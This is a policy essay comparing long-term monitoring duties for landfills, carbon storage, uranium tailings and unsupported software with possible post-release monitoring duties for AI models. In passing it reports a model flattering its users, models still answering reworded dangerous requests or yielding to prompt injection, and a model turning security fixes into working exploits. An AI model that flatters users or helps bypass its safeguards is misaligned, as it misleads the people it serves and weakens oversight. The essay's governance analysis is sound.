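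The 30-year default is not based on a finding about how long waste stays dangerous. In *Guidelines for Evaluating the Post-Closure Care Period for Hazardous Waste Disposal Facilities* (2016), Barnes Johnson, who then ran EPA's waste office, wrote that the default does not mean EPA had determined that 30 years would always be enough. Some sites may not need that long. An engineer quoted in Waste360's *Stakeholders Call for More Certain Landfill Post-closure Care Terms* said EPA acknowledges that in the 1980s it did not know how well landfill liners would perform under its new rules for household waste, which also set a 30-year term.

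### What the 2016 guidance asks

By 2016 many sites were approaching the end of their first 30 years, and state regulators needed a way to decide what to do next. Johnson's guidance, dated 15 December 2016 on EPA's *Guidelines for Evaluating and Adjusting the Post-Closure Care Period* page, is not binding, but regulators use it in individual decisions.

Many hazardous wastes break down slowly or not at all once buried, so they can still cause harm if care stops. A clean record gives only limited reassurance, because conditions change. Covers and liners have a finite design life, and animals can burrow through a cover. Groundwater can change direction after a run of wet or dry years, or when a town starts pumping from a new well. Johnson therefore advised that monitoring and maintenance may be appropriate until someone demonstrates either that the site's own features, such as its geology,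 adequately limit the risk of an escape, or that an escape would not cause unacceptable harm even if the engineering failed.

This test is demanding because the operator has to show what would happen without the pumps and repairs, and thirty years without a leak may only show that they worked.

The guidance lists ten criteria for regulators to consider. The first four are whether the operator treated the waste before burying it, what remains in the ground, how the landfill was built, and whether it still produces leachate. The others are the groundwater, the location, the site's history, any gas collection system, the cover, and the need for long-term controls such as limits on building. No single criterion is decisive, and some will not apply to every site. Regulators can also use the criteria to make monitoring less frequent during an extension, much as medicines regulators reduce their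 checks on older drugs.

Johnson recommended updating the list of chemicals to test for as scientific understanding changes. When regulators issued many of the original permits, for example, they had not identified vapour intrusion, in which fumes from contaminated ground or water seep into buildings, as a way people could be exposed. They later recognised this danger even though the waste itself had not changed. Better elicitation can likewise change the assessment of an unchanged AI model.

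The operator must supply the evidence for any decision, and if it is incomplete, the regulator can extend the monitoring period until the operator provides the rest. This gives the operator a reason to keep its wells working and its records in order. If its duty could end by default, it would benefit from knowing less. Johnson suggested looking at several years of data, perhaps ten, so that one dry spell does not make a site look safer than it is.

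Illinois courts have accepted that contamination can extend the duty of post-closure care. In *D&L Landfill, Inc. v. Illinois Pollution Control Board*, the operator of an ordinary landfill asked the state to certify that it had completed this care. The state refused because pollutants in the groundwater exceeded permitted levels. According to a summary by the Illinois State Bar Association, the appeals court held that this was sufficient reason to refuse.

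A post-closure permit lasts at most ten years, so an operator normally has to renew it at least twice in 30 years, and each renewal is an occasion for review. Johnson advised regulators to start gathering evidence at least 18 months before the permit or the care period ends, whichever comes first. A change in the length of care requires a public notice, a public meeting and a chance to comment. But no rule specifically requires regulators to tell neighbours when the care period simply runs out, so Johnson recommended that they do.

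### The Laraway landfill

Illinois applied the guidance to the Laraway landfill near Joliet, where two closed areas, Areas 1 and 2, contain hazardous waste. The Illinois Environmental Protection Agency accepted their closure on 10 September 1992, so the first 30 years ended in September 2022. On 30 July 2024, the agency told the operator, Waste Management of Illinois, to continue for at least another 30 years. The decision letter is an exhibit to Waste Management of Illinois' *Motion in Limine to Limit Proceedings to Issues Raised in Appeal* (2026).

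| Criterion | What Illinois EPA found at Laraway |
|---|---|
| Leachate | 824,265 gallons in 2022 and 1,023,250 gallons in 2023 |
| Remaining waste | Industrial waste, some of it hazardous, mixed with household rubbish in Area 1; containers of waste in Area 2 |
| Design | Below current minimum standards, with a leachate collection system added later |
| Gas | Area 1 still producing gas after nearly 32 years |
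| Long-term care | A continuing need for monitoring, repairs and limits on the use of the land |

The leachate figures are the strongest evidence. The volume rose by 24% in a year, more than three decades after closure, and under the guidance, leachate late in the care period is a possible sign that a cover or liner has failed. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, and a wet year could account for some of the increase. But even at the lower figure, someone has to collect and treat more than 2,000 gallons a day.

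In the letter, Illinois EPA relied on what could happen if care stopped, including the effects of climate change, which it told the operator to assess. It did not claim that waste from the two areas had reached the groundwater. This is consistent with the guidance, under which the operator has to show that the site is safe to leave and the regulator does not have to wait for a leak.

The decision came almost two years after the original period ended, although the guidance recommends settling the question well beforehand. The operator continued the work in the meantime. If it had stopped in September 2022, the state would have had to argue about a lapsed duty while leachate built up.

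### Money in case the operator fails

Operators must also provide financial assurance, which means money or guarantees that let the state continue the care if the company fails.

Illinois used to let the guaranteed sum shrink as the years passed. If C is the yearly cost of care and t is the number of years since closure, the operator had to guarantee

C × (30 − t)

The sum therefore fell to zero at the end of year 30, however much leachate the landfill still produced. In its 2024 decision Illinois EPA replaced this with a rolling guarantee of

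C × 30

at all times. For Areas 1 and 2 at Laraway the total is $16,456,185, or about $549,000 a year. Under the old formula the operator would have had to guarantee about $2.7 million after 25 years and nothing after 30.

The old formula makes sense only if care ends at year 30. If the regulator may extend it, the guarantee runs out just when the state learns that it still needs one. A company with closed landfills and no new income from them may also be more likely to fail by then. The rolling guarantee removes this gap, though the operator has to keep paying for a bond or tying up assets. The $16.5 million is a reserve for emergencies, and the operator pays the yearly costs of care separately.

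### The objection that care never ends

Operators have challenged the new approach at several Illinois sites. Waste Management of Illinois appealed against the Laraway decision in December 2024. The company argues that Illinois EPA has no authority to extend care beyond the first 30 years, used the wrong procedure, and cannot suddenly withdraw yearly reductions it had approved since 2008. In March 2026 the company asked the hearing officer to exclude evidence about the condition of the landfill, arguing that the appeal concerns only the agency's powers and procedures. That month Waste Management of Illinois (2026) also appealed against a similar guarantee for two other disposal areas.

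The most detailed argument concerns the Davis Junction landfill in northern Illinois, owned by BFI Waste Systems of North America. Its hazardous-waste section took in waste from 1976 to 1983, and the state certified its closure in December 1984. In 2023 Illinois EPA raised the guarantee from $484,460, which covered six years of care, to $2,589,796, which covers 30. The yearly cost rose only from about $81,000 to $86,000, so nearly all of the increase came from the added years.

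BFI Waste Systems of North America calls the new duty perpetual in its *Petitioner's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It points out that the state's rules set a 30-year period, which only the Illinois Pollution Control Board, a separate body, can extend, after finding that an extension is necessary. The rules use the word "perpetuity" for the notice that an owner must put on the deed, but not for post-closure care. BFI also quotes testimony from the agency manager who signed the decision. She said the risk at the site had not changed since 2018 and agreed under questioning that the 30-year period was "rolling and perpetual".

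Illinois EPA disputes that description. According to BFI Waste Systems of North America's *Reply to Illinois EPA's Response to Petitioner's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), the agency says it is extending care in 30-year steps until it can determine that the landfill no longer poses an unacceptable risk. *Respondent Illinois Environmental Protection Agency's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds that state rules require an operator to keep removing leachate until none is detected. Davis Junction produced an average of nearly 100,000 gallons of leachate a year between 2013 and 2023, with no consistent downward trend. The agency also notes that the operator chose in 1983 to leave the waste in place when it could have removed it.

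A duty that legally ends when a condition is met is still perpetual in practice if the landfill never meets the condition. BFI had reason to worry about this, because one member of the agency's staff testified that the presence of hazardous waste always poses a risk, and another was not certain that care could end while hazardous substances remained. If care can end only when no hazardous substances remain, no landfill containing heavy metals could qualify, and the operator would have no reason to spend money on making its site safer.

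But the case for a long duty does not depend on that test. When the same landfill came before the Pollution Control Board in 1988, the company estimated that leachate would take 164 years to reach the lower aquifer, a layer of rock that holds groundwater. The state thought it could take as little as about 55. Both estimates assumed an earlier plan that would have let leachate build up to a depth of 14 feet, so they do not apply directly to today's landfill. Even the state's shorter estimate, though, was almost twice the default period. If care had ended in 2014 without further checks, monitoring would have stopped before either side expected leachate to reach the aquifer.

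BFI says that it has never asked to be released from post-closure care. Its strongest argument is about who may decide whether care continues, and how. The agency did not mention leachate or the liner in its 2023 letter and raised them only during the appeal, and BFI argues that the law does not allow an agency to add reasons later. If the Board agrees, the state may have to start again with a formal request for an extension, even though the landfill would still be producing leachate. The main disagreement is about what happens if nobody acts when the period ends. The operators argue that they owe no further care unless the Board extends the period, while the agency argues that care continues until the site is safe.

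### A test for ending care

Foley Hoag, a law firm representing industry, raised the same worry in its comments on EPA's draft guidance. It asked for any example of EPA shortening a care period and summed up the likely length of an extension with "How does forever sound?" The firm argued that most sites reach some kind of equilibrium within 30 years, and that legal limits on land use should then be enough in almost all cases. That may work for a dry site with stable waste, but at Laraway a deed restriction would prevent building on the cover and would not pump out a million gallons of leachate.

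Others in the industry accept that some sites need longer monitoring but want a clear test for when it can end. Waste360 reports that two trade associations jointly called for an objective method based on each site's data. A director at the company Waste Management says that without one, regulators tend to extend the period by default. States that have tests use different ones. Florida and Washington look for functional stability, meaning active systems such as pumps can be switched off without harm. Kansas and Wisconsin look for organic stability, meaning the waste has rotted enough that what remains poses no serious risk.

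A method for deciding when to reduce or end care already existed for ordinary household landfills. In *Evaluating, Optimizing, or Ending Post-Closure Care at Municipal Solid Waste Landfills* (2006), ITRC, a coalition of state regulators, has the operator evaluate leachate, gas, groundwater and the cover in turn. The operator can reduce or end each kind of care when the data show that the landfill no longer poses a threat, given the planned use of the land, but the evaluation can also show that care must continue. Even after formal care ends, the owner must keep the land in its planned use and protect any remaining controls, a lighter duty that ITRC calls custodial care.

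ITRC was optimistic because of evidence that leachate and gas at many household landfills decline significantly in less than 30 years. Hazardous waste may not follow this pattern. About 96% of the hazardous waste that BFI reported at Davis Junction was sludge containing heavy metals, which do not decompose. Functional stability would be the more useful test there because it depends on whether the metals can escape, not on whether they are still present.

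### Carbon dioxide storage in the United States

Companies can capture carbon dioxide (CO₂) from a factory and inject it into porous rock deep underground, under a layer of rock that gas cannot easily pass through. The danger to drinking water is usually greatest during injection and soon after, when the pressure is high. The danger then falls as the pressure drops and some of the gas dissolves in salty water or becomes trapped in the pores. The wells are an exception because their steel and cement can deteriorate with age. Landfill liners also deteriorate, but no comparable natural process makes the heavy metals in a landfill safer.

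EPA's 2010 rules for carbon dioxide storage require the operator to monitor the site for 50 years after injection stops, unless the regulator approves a different period. An operator that proposes a different period in its permit application must provide substantial, site-specific evidence that the gas will no longer endanger underground sources of drinking water by the end of that period. The evidence includes models of how far the gas will spread and how quickly the pressure will fall, and information on how fast the rock will trap the gas, the quality of the rock above, any old wells through which the gas could leak, and the distance to drinking water.

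Once monitoring has begun, an operator can also ask to finish early by showing from actual measurements that the danger has passed. It always needs approval before closing the site. If it cannot show at the end of year 50 that no more monitoring is needed, it must submit a plan to continue until it can. The rules therefore settle the question that divides the parties in Illinois, since monitoring continues unless the operator proves it is no longer needed.

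Monitoring periods after injection can differ greatly between similar places. In Illinois, EPA approved a ten-year period for the Decatur site of the food company Archer Daniels Midland but kept the 50-year default for FutureGen, a power plant project that its backers later abandoned. In 2024 EPA found that fluid at Decatur had escaped from the permitted zone through a corroded monitoring well. A longer period would not have prevented the leak, because injection was still under way. But the case is a reason to be cautious about setting a short period from forecasts made before injection starts. It also shows that monitoring can create risks, since each deep well is a possible route for the gas to escape.

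Operators must guarantee funds for plugging the wells, monitoring the site and responding to emergencies until EPA approves closure. Federal rules do not transfer the site to the government after closure, and the operator can still be liable for damage. Some states do allow a transfer. North Dakota, for example, can take over a site ten years after injection ends if the operator shows that the carbon dioxide is stable and unlikely to leave the storage area. The state then pays for monitoring from a fund that operators paid into for each ton they injected.

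### The EU's transfer to the state

The EU's 2009 directive on carbon dioxide storage makes transfer to the state a normal stage in the life of a storage site. After closure, the operator remains responsible for monitoring the site, repairing leaks and handing over emission allowances for any gas that escapes. These duties pass to the state when the operator meets four conditions.

- All available evidence must indicate that the CO₂ will stay completely and permanently contained.
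- A minimum period must have passed. The national authority sets its length, which must be at least 20 years unless the authority is convinced earlier that the gas is contained.
- The operator must have made its financial contribution.
- The operator must have sealed the site and removed the injection equipment.

To meet the first condition, the operator has to report that the gas has behaved as its models predicted, that there is no detectable leakage, and that the site is moving towards long-term stability. Comparing the models with what happened is useful because if the gas has moved in an unexpected direction, the operator does not understand the site, even if nothing has leaked. The European Commission can give the national authority a non-binding opinion on its draft decision.

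Routine inspections stop after the transfer. The state can reduce monitoring to a level that would still detect a leak, and must increase it again if it finds one. It can recover its costs from the former operator if the operator was at fault, for example because it hid information, supplied deficient data or was negligent. Without this rule, a company could gain by concealing a problem until the state took over.

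The operator's contribution must cover at least the expected cost of monitoring for 30 years after the transfer. If monitoring costs €200,000 a year, the minimum is about €6 million before any adjustment for interest. With a return of 1% a year above inflation, that money would last about 36 years. To pay for monitoring indefinitely at the same return, the operator would have to contribute €20 million. The minimum covers only monitoring, so taxpayers would have to pay for an expensive repair in the fortieth year unless the authority had asked for more at the start. Large-scale storage in the EU is too recent for anyone to have tested the transfer on a full-sized site.

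This arrangement gives the operator a reason to do good work, because good work can eventually free it from responsibility for the site. It also moves the least predictable costs to the public. A state is more likely than a company to exist in 200 years, so the transfer makes it more likely that someone will still be responsible for the gas.

### Uranium mill tailings

Uranium mills crush ore and extract the metal, leaving a sandy waste called tailings. Tailings contain radium, which has a half-life of about 1,600 years and gives off radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. By the 1970s several American mills had closed and left their tailings behind, and federal and state governments had to pay for the cleanup. The Uranium Mill Tailings Radiation Control Act of 1978 was meant to prevent a repeat at mills that were still licensed.

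Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, the operator must cover the tailings so that they stay under control for 1,000 years, as far as is reasonably achievable, and for at least 200 years. It must also meet limits on radon and groundwater contamination and guarantee funding for the work in advance. The licence can end only when the regulator is satisfied that the operator has done all this. Nobody can observe a cover for 200 years first, so the regulator has to rely on engineering calculations and a much shorter period of measurement.

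The operator then transfers the land and the tailings to the federal government, or to the state if the state wants them. The custodian is usually the US Department of Energy, which holds a long-term care licence with no end date and must inspect each site at least once a year. The operator's duty ends when it passes a test, but the government must keep monitoring permanently.

To pay for this, the operator makes a single payment of at least $250,000 in 1978 dollars, adjusted for inflation. The sum assumes that the money earns 1% a year above inflation and that the government spends only the interest. If F is the payment and c is the yearly cost of surveillance,

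F = c / 0.01

The minimum payment therefore provides $2,500 a year in 1978 dollars. At 2025 prices, the payment is about $1.2 million and yields about $12,000 a year. That income might cover a short visit and a report, but probably not regular groundwater tests or repairs. The regulator can require a larger payment if it expects a site to need more than the basic inspection, but it has to predict this before the licence ends.

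The evidence suggests that the minimum payment is too low. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned in 1995 that the payment might not cover even basic surveillance. The money goes into the US Treasury's general fund rather than a separate fund for each site, so the custodian depends on the budget Congress approves each year. This arrangement protects the sites from bad investments, and taxpayers cover any shortfall, but a future Congress could decide to spend less on the sites.

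Problems appeared at the Bluewater site in New Mexico after the Department of Energy took it over in 1997. Uranium in the groundwater later exceeded the permitted level in one monitoring well, and part of the cover sank enough for rainwater to collect on it. The department had to pay for further investigation long after the operator had made its payment. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) reported that the department's office for closed sites had not planned for those that might need new cleanup beyond its expertise and resources.

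## Software support periods and what follows their end

A government takes over the tailings when a uranium mill closes, but usually nobody takes over a piece of software when the company behind it stops supporting it. The company stops fixing security flaws on a date it has often announced years ahead, and some people keep using the software after that. This puts others at risk too, because an infected computer can attack the ones it connects to.

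### Windows XP

Microsoft supported Windows XP for more than 12 years, from its release in 2001 until April 2014. Large organisations could then buy "custom support", under which Microsoft kept writing fixes for them, but most users got nothing more. Three years later, XP still ran on about 7% of desktop computers, according to Net Applications, which estimated market shares from web traffic.

In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the way Windows shares files, but only for the versions it still supported. Organisations running XP could not apply the update (Krebs on Security, 2017). In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw. On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry began to spread through the flaw, encrypting victims' files and demanding payment to unlock them.

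Colon reports in *Windows 7 Computers Impacted Most By WannaCry, Experts Say* that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 organisations in 150 countries. England's National Health Service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost to the service at £92 million.

Microsoft then made an exception to its end date. *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (Microsoft, 2017) announced the "highly unusual step" of giving all customers a fix for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003. Microsoft probably had one ready because it was already writing fixes for customers with custom support. A month later, it again offered updates to users of older versions because it saw a higher risk of attacks by government organisations (Microsoft, 2017).

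### Which computers WannaCry infected

Only a tiny share of the computers WannaCry infected ran Windows XP, though many early reports blamed XP. The security company Kaspersky Lab found that 98% of the infected machines ran Windows 7. According to Dark Reading's *WannaCry Hit Windows 7 Machines Most*, the 64-bit edition accounted for 60%. In Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*, Kaspersky's research director, Costin Raiu, said he had seen fewer than a dozen cases on XP, most of them apparently testers who had infected their own machines.

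These figures cover only computers that ran Kaspersky's software. Ars Technica also cites an estimate by another firm, BitSight, that 67% of infections hit Windows 7. Even the lower figure is well above Windows 7's share of desktop computers, which TechRadar's *WannaCry hit Windows 7 systems hardest, new research shows* gives as 48.5%.

When the WannaCry attack began in May 2017, Microsoft still supported Windows 7 and had released a fix two months earlier. Most victims could have installed the fix but had not, so a longer support period would not have helped them. Windows 7 was so common that if only one in seven of its users had skipped the March update, as many computers would have been exposed as there were Windows XP computers in the world.

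XP had the same flaw, however, so its low number of infections does not show that it was safe. Researchers at the security company Kryptos Logic found that WannaCry usually crashed XP computers before it could infect them. Better-written ransomware might have spread through them easily.

The delay between a fix and its installation has probably become more dangerous since then. Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks also applies to old software. When a company fixes a flaw in a new version, an attacker can study the fix and look for the same flaw in an older version that will never get one.

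### How the EU sets a minimum support period

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the broadest law so far on how long software makers must keep fixing flaws. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network and that companies supply commercially in the EU. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027.

The manufacturer sets the support period, which must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The manufacturer has to consider what users can reasonably expect, what the product is for and any EU law on its lifetime. It may also consider the support periods of similar products and of the main components it buys from others.

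The support period must be at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time, in which case it matches the expected use. For example, the Act says the maker of a contact-tracing app for a pandemic might need to support it only until the pandemic ends. Five years is often too short. The Act lists operating systems, routers and video-editing software among the products that people commonly use for longer, and industrial control systems can last much longer.

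A manufacturer saves money by underestimating how long its product will last. To limit this, the Act requires manufacturers to record their reasons for choosing a support period and show them to regulators on request. National regulators are also expected to publish the average support periods for each type of product, which should expose unusually short ones. If the periods for a type of product are inadequate, the European Commission can set a higher minimum.

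During the support period, the manufacturer must fix flaws without delay, provide free security updates and test the product regularly. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), under guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026, the manufacturer cannot simply repeat the same tests but must review whether new threats call for new ones. An AI model needs the same kind of review as elicitation methods improve, even if the model itself has not changed.

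Buyers must be able to see, at the time of purchase, the month and year when support will end. Where technically feasible, the product must also notify its users when that date arrives. Businesses that build on a hosted AI model usually get only a few months' notice of its retirement, which is too late to help them choose between models at the start of a project.

| Duty under the Cyber Resilience Act | How long it lasts |
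|---|---|
| Fixing security flaws | The support period |
| Keeping each security update available | Ten years after its release, or the rest of the support period if that is longer |
| Keeping technical documentation | Ten years after the product goes on the market, or the support period if that is longer |
| Reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents | No end date |

Suppose a company sells a router in January 2028 with five years of support and releases its last fix in December 2032. It must keep that fix available for ten years, until December 2042. But it can withdraw an update from March 2029 in March 2039, so someone who resets the router in 2040 can count only on updates released in the previous ten years. Flaws discovered after support ends in January 2033 may remain unfixed.

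Software often comes out in successive versions, which complicates its support dates. Under the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, each version should have its own declared support period, according to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Orrick reports that a substantial modification does not automatically restart the period, but the manufacturer has to reassess whether the period is still long enough.

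The Act does little about manufacturers that go out of business. A company about to close must warn regulators and, as far as possible, its users, but unlike the operator of a hazardous-waste landfill, it does not have to set aside money for someone else to continue the work.

### Reporting flaws after support ends

The duty to report began on 11 September 2026, earlier than the rest. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For a severe security incident, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into a company's updates, the final report is due within a month after the fuller notification.

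These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the site opened on the day the duty began. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how they can protect themselves.

The reporting duty covers older products than the duty to fix flaws does. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that it applies to products already on the market, whereas most of the Act will apply to products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them. The reporting duty also has no end date, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that, under the July guidance, manufacturers must keep reporting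 after support ends.

If attackers start exploiting a flaw in a ten-year-old security camera, the manufacturer must warn the authorities within a day but does not have to repair the camera. If it never produces a fix, the 14-day period for its final report may never start. The warning is still useful because owners can disconnect the camera and network operators can block the attack.

According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the law does not require manufacturers to search their old products for such attacks, although a customer's complaint or a news report can be enough to start the 24 hours. US state laws on frontier AI models have the same limit. It probably matters less for ordinary software, because independent researchers can examine a copy of an old program and tell its maker what they find, which they cannot do with a hosted model that its developer has retired.

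The reporting system may change again. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that EU governments want national entry points for reports of cyber incidents instead of a single European one. The European Parliament had yet to agree its position. The article describes changes to how companies report incidents and does not mention support periods.

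### AI products and open-source software

Whether the Act covers an AI product depends partly on where the software runs. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers an app installed on a phone but normally not a web application that people reach only through a browser. By that reasoning, it would cover a company's chatbot phone app but not the same chatbot on a website. The servers that run the model would probably count as part of the phone app, because the app could not answer questions without them.

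The Cyber Resilience Act also deals only with cybersecurity. A flaw that lets someone trick an AI assistant into revealing a user's emails would probably count as a vulnerability, but the Act does not require anyone to fix or report a fault as serious as a model giving a patient the wrong dose of a drug.

Some products will come under both this law and the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those in the AI Act, but the duties under the two laws can end at different times. If a company supports a CV-screening program for five years and employers use it for eight, the AI Act would probably require the company to monitor the program's performance for all eight years, but the company would have no duty to fix security flaws in the last three. A regulator could object that the support period should have been eight years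 from the start. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish guidance on how the two laws fit together.

The Act covers open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on, only if someone supplies it commercially, so a volunteer who publishes a free program has no support period to meet. A publisher who charges for the program counts as a manufacturer, and one who uses a free program to sell other services may too. "Stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software that businesses use, have lighter duties. They need a security policy and must cooperate with regulators, and from December 2027 they must report exploited flaws in software they help to develop.

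Companies that build free components into their own products have the main responsibility. They must handle flaws in those components throughout the product's support period, even if the volunteers who wrote the components no longer work on them. A company that writes a fix must share it with whoever maintains the component.

It is unclear how these rules apply to open-weight models. The Act defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, but a model's weights are numbers that training produced, not code that a person wrote. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, which requires a security review from the largest hosting companies, may also be too restrictive to count as open source. Z.ai sells access to its models as well, so a regulator could treat the free weights as part of a business. Z.ai would then have to provide several years of security fixes for files it cannot update on other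 people's computers.

### Ways to ease the end of support

Paid extended support gives users more time. When support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, Microsoft offered businesses up to three more years of security fixes. The price is $61 per computer for the first year and doubles each year after that, for a total of $427 over three years. The rising price gives businesses a growing reason to replace old computers.

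Paid support extensions leave users who can't pay exposed, and their computers can then infect others. The Cyber Resilience Act requires free updates during the support period but does not appear to stop a company from charging afterwards. A company might therefore want a short support period followed by a profitable extension, which is another reason for regulators to check how long people use a product.

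Free emergency fixes, like the one for XP, protect everyone but make the end date less credible. Some organisations may put off an expensive upgrade because they expect another free fix. Microsoft could reasonably accept that drawback in May 2017, when an attack was already spreading.

When support ends, a company can also hand its code to someone else. The Cyber Resilience Act suggests, but does not require, that manufacturers consider publishing the source code or passing it under contract to a company that promises to keep fixing flaws. A handover works if somebody has the skills and money to continue, and if users hear about the new supplier and trust it. Publishing the code also helps attackers search for flaws, so a contract is safer when no community is ready to maintain the software.

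Releasing an AI model's weights, such as GPT-4o's, would let others keep the model running for the people who miss it, but would not give them a practical way to repair its flaws.

The most drastic option when support ends is for the vendor to disable the software. Adobe announced in 2017 that it would end support for Flash Player, a program that ran animations and games on websites, at the end of 2020. From 12 January 2021 it also blocked Flash content from running in the player. This protected people who would never have removed the program. But some organisations still depended on it, and South Africa's tax agency released its own browser so that taxpayers could keep using its Flash forms. For people who rely on a factory controller or a medical implant, a shutdown could do more harm than an unpatched security flaw.

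Retiring a hosted model is also a forced shutdown, and no old copies stay in use if the company ends all access to it. The company can easily enforce the end date, but its customers have to replace the model whether or not they are ready.

### Why patching does not carry over to AI models

Programmers can usually fix a security flaw by changing a small part of a program. They find the faulty lines, rewrite them, and rerun the attack to check that it fails. The Cyber Resilience Act relies on this when it requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from new features.

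A flaw in a model's behaviour often can't be traced to one place in the model, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights working together. A developer usually can't pick out the weights that make a model flatter its users. It can train the model further, but this may change other behaviour too. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the entire previous version of GPT-4o to stop its flattery. Researchers can edit a single fact in a model's weights, but these edits can disturb related answers and are poorly suited to changing a general tendency such as flattery.

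Repairs to a model are also harder to verify. A model trained to refuse a dangerous request may still answer a reworded version. Better training has made prompt injection less successful but has not stopped it. A developer can report that a flaw now causes trouble less often, but can seldom show that it is gone.

The closest equivalent to patching a model is changing something outside it. A company that hosts a model can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt within hours, and can undo the change if it causes problems. The model can still produce harmful answers, however, so someone who gets past the filter can obtain them. The software around the model, such as the app, the server code and the controls on which tools the model may use, can be patched in the usual way.

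If none of this is enough, the developer has to replace the model, which affects everything customers have built on it. Suppose a company uses a model for a ten-step task, and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. The whole task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A new model gets nine of the steps right 99.5% of the time but the tenth only 90% of the time, perhaps because it formats dates differently. The task now succeeds about 86% of the time, even though the new model is better at nine of the ten steps. The company can probably fix the tenth step by rewriting its instructions, but first it has to find the problem.

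The Cyber Resilience Act lets a software maker fix flaws only in its newest version if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their hardware and software. Few businesses could replace an AI model on those terms, because they would have to test their products again and often rewrite their prompts. For a medical device, a new model could also require a new regulatory assessment. What a company has learned about the old model's errors may not apply to the new one, so it has to look for problems again.

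## How a monitoring duty for AI models could be designed

Setting a monitoring period for an AI model is harder than setting an end date for software support, because nobody knows at release whether the model will become more or less dangerous with age. Lawmakers could require monitoring for a fixed number of years, for as long as the product is available, or for a default period that continues until the company shows that the model is safe. Or they could have a public body monitor the whole field instead of each model.

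### What a two-year period misses

Suppose people use a model for ten years, and each year it causes r times as much harm as the year before. A monitoring period of w years then misses this share of the ten-year total:

(rʷ − r¹⁰) / (1 − r¹⁰)

If the harm is constant (r = 1), the formula does not work and the share is simply (10 − w)/10.

| Yearly harm | Missed by a two-year period | Missed by a five-year period | Missed by a nine-year period |
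|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Stays constant | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Doubles every year | 99.7% | 97% | 50% |

Here "missed" means that the harm happens when nobody has a duty to look for it. Monitoring would not have prevented all of it.

Doubling for ten years is an extreme assumption, since the last year would bring 512 times as much harm as the first. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that the gains from better tools must eventually shrink if the weights stay the same. But even if the harm doubles only three times and then stays level, a two-year monitoring period still misses 95% of it.

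Early data can sometimes show whether a model's incidents are falling, steady or rising. If there were 40 incidents in the first year, the second year should bring about 20, 40 or 80, and those numbers are easy to tell apart. But if there were only two, the second year should bring about one, two or four, and chance could easily produce any of them. A catastrophe that happens once in decades will probably not appear in either year's data.

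### A fixed period

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the three US state laws set a fixed number of years for monitoring a model. The closest AI proposal, by Anderljung and colleagues, is that a doubtful model could be cleared after about 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk. The FDA's 36-month limit on studies of medical devices is a precedent from another field.

A small company can budget for two years of monitoring far more easily than for an open-ended duty, and a regulator can check compliance against fixed dates. An end date also frees skilled testers to work on new models, which usually have the most dangerous abilities.

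The main objection, shown in the table, is that the monitoring period works well only if harm falls quickly. Anyone who intends harm can also wait for a published end date to pass.

Starting the monitoring period later would help catch delayed harm. The FDA counts the follow-up period for gene therapies from each patient's treatment. For a hosted model, a two-year period could begin when the last user loses access, so that the effects of even the last conversations would be monitored for two years. This would not work for an open-weight model, because it has no last day of use.

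### A duty for the life of the product

The EU's rules take this approach, and so does *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The paper proposes that monitoring be proportionate to the risk and run from deployment to decommissioning, and that organisations revise it after updates or new signs of danger. The rule is simple, and it makes sense because a company that is still selling a model has the logs, the staff who understand the system and the income to pay for the work.

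Under a product-life rule, the company also chooses when the duty to monitor ends. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source applications cope with shutdowns, cites trackers that put the typical life of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. OpenAI scheduled six older models, including GPT-4 and o1, for shutdown on the same day in October 2026. Under this rule, its duty to monitor all six could have ended that day. The rule gives a company a reason to retire a model early if monitoring produces awkward results.

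Harm can also continue inside the organisations that used a system. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The algorithm counted dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. According to reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

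Officials' decisions did much of the damage in that case, and most chatbot conversations do not leave a fraud mark on someone's file. But a company could build a similar screening tool on a general-purpose model. If the developer then retired the model, the tool's past judgements would stay in the records and could influence new decisions. The developer would not see these effects if it monitored only its own logs.

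### A default period that continues until the company shows safety

US rules on hazardous-waste landfills and carbon dioxide storage combine a default monitoring period with a test for when monitoring can end. A similar rule for AI might require a company to monitor a model for two years, and then until a regulator accepts evidence that the model no longer needs monitoring. As with landfills, the duty would continue if the evidence was incomplete or the regulator was slow to decide.

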